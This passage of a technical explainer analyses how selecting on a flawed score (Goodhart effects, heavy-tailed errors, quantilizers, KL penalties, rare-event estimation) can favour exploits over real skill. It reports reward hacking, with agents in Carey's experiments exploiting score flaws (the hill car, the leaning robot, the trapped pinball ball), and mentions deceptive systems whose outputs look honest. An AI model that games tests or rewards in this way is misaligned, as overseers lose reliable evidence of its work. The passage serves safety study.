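| 10 | practically 100% | 45% | 2.7% |

If outstanding work is only moderately rarer than very good work, the builder can set a high target before the flaw matters. But with any of these tails, a flaw that lets work pass however high the target is will eventually account for most successes as the target rises.

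### Errors in the score

Most tests have errors of many sizes, rather than a single bug that passes everything. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, models the measured score in this case as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. The builder conditions on *U* being at least *t*, and we want to know how the average of *V* changes as *t* grows.

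For heavy-tailed errors, *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

In the limit, demanding a higher score achieves nothing. The theorem has four conditions:

- The error is independent of the true value.
- The true value has a finite mean.
- The error is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If we add two independent errors, the chance that the sum exceeds a very high level approaches twice the chance that a single error does. In other words, a huge total almost always comes from one huge error, not two large ones. Power laws and lognormal distributions qualify.
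- The tail of *V* is lighter than the tail of *X* by more than a factor of *t*.

The proof divides the ways of reaching *t* by the size of *V*. A very negative *V* requires an even larger error *X*, so two unlikely things have to happen. Two unlikely things are also needed if *V* and *X* are both moderately large, when one would be enough. An enormous *V* is less likely than an enormous *X* because *V* has the lighter tail. That leaves an ordinary *V* with an enormous *X*, and in that region the tail of *X* is so flat that slightly better outputs have hardly any advantage over slightly worse ones.

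The opposite happens if the error's tail is light enough that the chance of exceeding *t* + 1 divided by the chance of exceeding *t* goes to zero as *t* grows. Then, if *V* is independent of the error and has a finite mean and no upper limit, its average among the accepted outputs grows without bound.

Suppose *V* follows a standard normal curve. The average true value of the accepted outputs is then approximately:

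| Threshold on the score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error (inverse cube) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 0.03 |

When errors are normal and the same size as the true value, about half of a high score comes from the true value. With exponential errors, which fall between the two theorems, the true value levels off as the target gets rarer. With power-law errors, the true value rises at first and then drifts back towards zero.

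True value can also have a heavy tail, as trading profits do, so a trading agent's best results may be real. If *V* and *X* had the same power-law tail, each would produce half of the extreme scores, and that split would stay the same however high the builder raised the threshold.

Independence is the condition that most often fails in practice. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example where *V* is standard normal and the score is exactly right for very good and very bad outputs, but has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre ones, those with *V* between −1 and 1. The error averages zero for every value of *V*, and its tail is light. Even so, at a threshold of 4 about 99.8% of the accepted outputs are mediocre ones with a lucky error. (The paper puts the limiting average of *V* at 0. It should be 1, because the best of the mediocre outputs need the least luck, but in either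 case further selection stops helping.)

### How this relates to KL penalties

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that a policy can exploit heavy-tailed errors with almost no KL divergence, and the proof uses partial conditioning. The policy raises the total probability of outputs with reward above *t* from *p* to *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*, by multiplying each output's probability by the same factor. This is the minimum-KL policy for a success target of *q* = *c*/*t*. The average reward rises by about *c* or more, because outputs worth at least *t* now occur with probability *c*/*t*.

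The divergence is roughly (*c*/*t*) ln(*c*/(*tp*)), so it depends on how fast ln(1/*p*) grows with *t*. For an inverse-cube tail and *c* = 10, the divergence is 0.15 nats at *t* = 1,000 and 0.0003 at *t* = 1,000,000. For an exponential tail, it is about 10 nats at both values of *t*. With a heavy tail, ln(1/*p*) grows more slowly than any multiple of *t*, so the divergence goes to zero.

Full conditioning sets *q* = 1 and always has a KL divergence of ln(1/*p*) nats from the base policy, so it never produces the error at a small KL divergence. The KL result establishes that a bad policy exists, which training may or may not find, whereas the threshold result describes the one policy that conditioning produces.

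A bounded reward prevents the KL problem but not the threshold problem. If a pass/fail verdict comes from a score with heavy-tailed errors, those errors still cause most of the passes at a high threshold.

### What reward models look like

*Catastrophic Goodhart* examined two open reward models, networks trained to score text as human raters would, to find out which kind of tail occurs in practice. One had 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, had 7 billion. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are not a realistic reference policy.

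They also searched directly for text with extreme scores. The best result was so improbable under the chat model that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 nats from that model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Conditioning could give a policy far more reward at the same divergence.

So these reward models seem to be light-tailed, but the samples could easily miss a rare flaw. If Starling had a flaw that passed one text in a million, a histogram of 16,000 samples would show no sign of it 98 times out of 100. Earlier experiments found that true quality falls when a policy optimises hard against a reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes this to errors that depend on the true value, since light-tailed errors independent of it should not cause the fall.

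### A threshold that selects for volatility

High thresholds can select the wrong thing even if the score has no errors. Russo gives an example with 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1. One machine pays close to 0.9 nearly every time. The other 99 average 0.5, but most of their payouts are near 0 or near 1. The reference policy plays all the machines equally often, and the builder wants a high average payout.

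Russo varies the shapes of the 99 ordinary machines. If we give them all the same shape, from the middle of that range, we can calculate what one round of conditioning does at each threshold:

| Payout that counts as success | Ordinary machine succeeds | Good machine succeeds | Plays on the good machine afterwards | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
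| Above 0.8 | 30% | 92% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Above 0.9 | 20% | 58% | 2.8% | 0.511 |
| Above 0.95 | 14% | 25% | 1.7% | 0.507 |
| Above 0.99 | 6.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The good machine usually pays well but rarely pays extremely well. A threshold of 0.8 favours it, while a threshold of 0.99 nearly eliminates it and leaves the average payout lower than before. Success is not rare even at 0.99, since the reference still achieves it about 6% of the time. If the unreliable options have the fatter upper tail, an overly strict target can therefore do damage long before the catastrophe bound becomes useless.

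For comparison, Russo describes a "faithful" way to turn payouts into successes, which is to label each play a success at random with probability equal to its payout. Conditioning on these labels always improves the average payout, here to 0.507. In any situation, the gain from a threshold compared with the gain from faithful labels is

$$\frac{\text{gain from threshold}}{\text{gain from faithful labels}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}} \times \text{correlation}.$$

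Here *Ĩ* and *I* are the action-influences under the two definitions of success, and the correlation is between each action's advantages under those definitions. At 0.8 the ratio is about 2.6, because the threshold separates the machines more sharply. At 0.99 it is about −1, because the threshold now ranks the wrong machines higher.

*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* found a related problem in an older search method, which repeatedly samples solutions, keeps the best-scoring fraction and searches near those. When scores are noisy, the method improves a quantile of the results, not their average. A version modified to optimise the average fixed this and could find better solutions.

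### Early experiments with quantilizers

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three games where the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In the first, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line, but its score measured how far right it was. In the second, a simulated hopping robot had to move forward, but it got its score for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer wanted to forbid.

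Agents trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring recordings of human play and did better than these agents every time.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the recordings. In the hopping game, a quantilizer that kept the top 1% clearly beat the imitator, but those that kept more barely improved on it. In the other two games, including pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theory suggested the reverse, because its guarantee applied only to pinball.

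The experiments provide little evidence about extreme conditioning. The top 1% of the hopping data was about 38 runs out of 3,835, and 1% of the pinball data would be about four. An exploit that people use once in a million games almost certainly wouldn't appear in datasets this small, so selecting from them wouldn't make it common.

### How much to keep, and whether to cut off the top

Carey's companion essay, *When to use quantilization*, explains how the best fraction of actions to keep depends on the score. Keeping a smaller fraction raises both the expected score and the upper bound on hidden harm. If scores are normally distributed and the reference's hidden harm averages 0.01 in the same units, the guaranteed performance (expected score minus that bound) is 1.66 for the top 10%, 1.94 for the top 2.5%, 1.67 for the top 1% and −6.6 for the top 0.1%. Quantilizing helps when some fairly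 common actions are much better than average; otherwise, imitation is best.

A commenter on the essay applied the idea to teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test results. If teachers get a pass/fail bonus with a suitable cutoff, good teachers can expect to earn the bonus by teaching well, and only bad ones need to teach to the test. If the school raised the cutoff far enough, good teachers would presumably have to teach to the test too. Carey replied that nobody had yet shown that teachers would limit how far they exploit the measure.

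*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting the fraction by how much the agent knows about its true goal, so that it optimises less in unfamiliar situations. A builder who knew that the flaw in the test lets through one output in a million could choose the threshold of 4.1, which keeps about one in 50,000. But builders rarely know the rate of a flaw they haven't found.

Some people who discuss quantilizers suggest also discarding the very top of the distribution, for instance by sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The drawbacks are small. The builder keeps 9% of the reference distribution instead of 10%, so the cap on the probability ratio rises from 10 to about 11, and the average score falls.

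Whether accepting only a limited range of scores helps depends on what scores the bad outputs get. If the flaw in the test gives a perfect score, accepting only scores between 5 and 6 removes all the passes it produces and loses 0.3% of the skilled passes. If the flaw gives a random score between 0 and 10, the same range reduces its share from 64% to 26%. If it gives whatever score is needed to pass, the range has no effect. In the slot-machine example, accepting payouts between 0.8 and 0.95 puts the good machine at 4.3% of plays, compared with 3.0% when accepting everything above 0.8.

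Taylor's theorem still applies, so a builder with no information about where the harm lies can't improve on an ordinary quantilizer's guarantee by cutting off the highest scores. Using a cutoff means assuming that the harm is concentrated among those scores. This assumption works badly when errors are heavy-tailed, because at a high enough threshold, even the scores just above it are mostly error.

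Another suggestion is to always take the action at the 99th percentile instead of sampling. That gives up the guarantee altogether. *When to use quantilization* warns that a rule that always picks a single action can pick one with unlimited hidden harm. If the reference takes that action once in a billion times, always taking it makes it a billion times as likely.

### Whether training finds the likeliest routes

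These shares describe the exact conditioned distribution. Training a model to succeed may produce a different mix, because training finds the routes that are easy to find, which need not be the most probable ones.

If a method amplifies one route more than another, it multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the two amplification factors. Under exact conditioning at a threshold of 4, the flaw accounts for 3% of successes. If training amplifies the flaw a thousand times more than skill, that share becomes 97%. A method can also underuse the flaw. At a threshold of 6, a method that has learned only the skilled route would never use the flaw, although exact conditioning would use it nearly every time.

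Direct evidence comes from *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the probability that a language model does something very unlikely. The method is to train an altered copy of the model in which the event is common, sample from it, and correct for how much more likely each sample is under the copy than under the original. The ideal copy is the original policy conditioned on success. If the copy favours some successes and neglects others, the estimates become unreliable.

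The method was tested on 319 events, some as rare as 10⁻⁹, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The events were chosen to be simple, with true probabilities that could be checked independently, such as the appearance of a particular word or a high score from a profanity classifier.

For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts from the smaller model, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting the training of the copy, the method was more than 800 times as efficient on average. With only 128 samples, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 15 of the truth, on average across events.

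The method was less effective when there were more ways to succeed. One set of events required three given words in a fixed order, and another allowed any order. In the best cases, the method needed about 2,100 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the fixed order, but only 196 times fewer for any order. Once training was counted, the best gains were 35-fold and 11-fold. Yang and colleagues explain that the copy has to keep all the possible orders in proportion, which is much harder than learning one.

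Training tends to concentrate on a few successes that are easy to discover. This can reinforce itself, because a neglected route stops appearing in the samples, and the remaining samples don't reveal that it is missing. A penalty for moving away from the original model reduces the problem. When the penalty was too weak, the trained copy collapsed onto a narrow set of successes and the estimates were far too low, but when it was too strong, the event stayed too rare to sample. Adjusting the penalty during training worked better than either, though no check on the samples can rule out a route that never appears in them.

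Underestimates are the more dangerous error here. In the flawed test example, a copy that misses the flaw at threshold 6 would give a success rate of 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁶, and every success it produced would look like excellent work.

*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in simpler mathematical problems. Search that repeatedly climbs towards higher scores from different starting points can systematically miss whole regions of success. The paper also proves that the normal distribution closest to the successes in KL can be too narrow. The estimates then have infinite variance, even though the fit looks good. The proposed remedy forces the fitted distribution to stay wide, which guarantees finite variance but not an accurate estimate from a limited number of samples.

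Ordinary training may end up further from the ideal. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* noted that common reinforcement learning algorithms seem to have trouble reaching the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Filtering avoids this bias but takes too much compute for the rarest targets.

Yang and colleagues studied harmless, easily recognised events in small models. Their results make it plausible that builders can measure some very rare routes with a reasonable amount of compute, but don't establish that a model trained to succeed at a difficult task will use the routes in their natural proportions.

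### Measuring the routes for a given task

To find out which routes take over in a particular task, a builder would measure the probability of each route under the reference policy at several levels of difficulty. The reference policy has to be the model that the builder will condition, not the people it imitates.

With the flawed test, about three million draws give a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. The same draws serve every threshold, but the number of passing outputs to inspect falls from about 4,050 at threshold 3 to about 98 at threshold 4 and about four at threshold 5. A moderately strict threshold is a good place to look because it removes most ordinary outputs but leaves enough skilled ones for comparison.

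The builder can then plot the negative logarithm of each route's probability against the threshold. For skill, it is 6.6 nats at threshold 3 and 10.4 at threshold 4, while for the flaw it is 13.8 at both. Extending the two curves gives a crossover between 4 and 5, before anyone has conditioned on a target that extreme. A builder who can't tell the routes apart can still check how fast *p* falls as the threshold rises. From threshold 5 to 6, it should fall by a factor of about 290 if skill is the only route, but by a factor of 1.3 if the flaw is also available.

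For routes too rare to sample directly, a builder could use a method like that of Yang and colleagues, with "success by this route" as the event to estimate. Estimating each route separately keeps an easy one from hiding the others, but the builder has to think of each route first. For an agent in an uncertain world, the measurement should also separate the agent's choices from luck, which the agent can't reproduce. After training, the builder can compare how often the new policy uses each route with the measured proportions. A large difference would mean that the training method itself had favoured some routes.

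This works only if someone can tell which route an output took. A reader could probably spot an output that exploits a bug, but not a deceptive system's solution that looks exactly like an honest system's.

If a flaw never appears in three million draws, its rate is probably below 10⁻⁶. That bound is good enough for a threshold of 4, where the flaw would account for at most about 3% of passes, but at a threshold of 5 the flaw could still account for as much as 78%.
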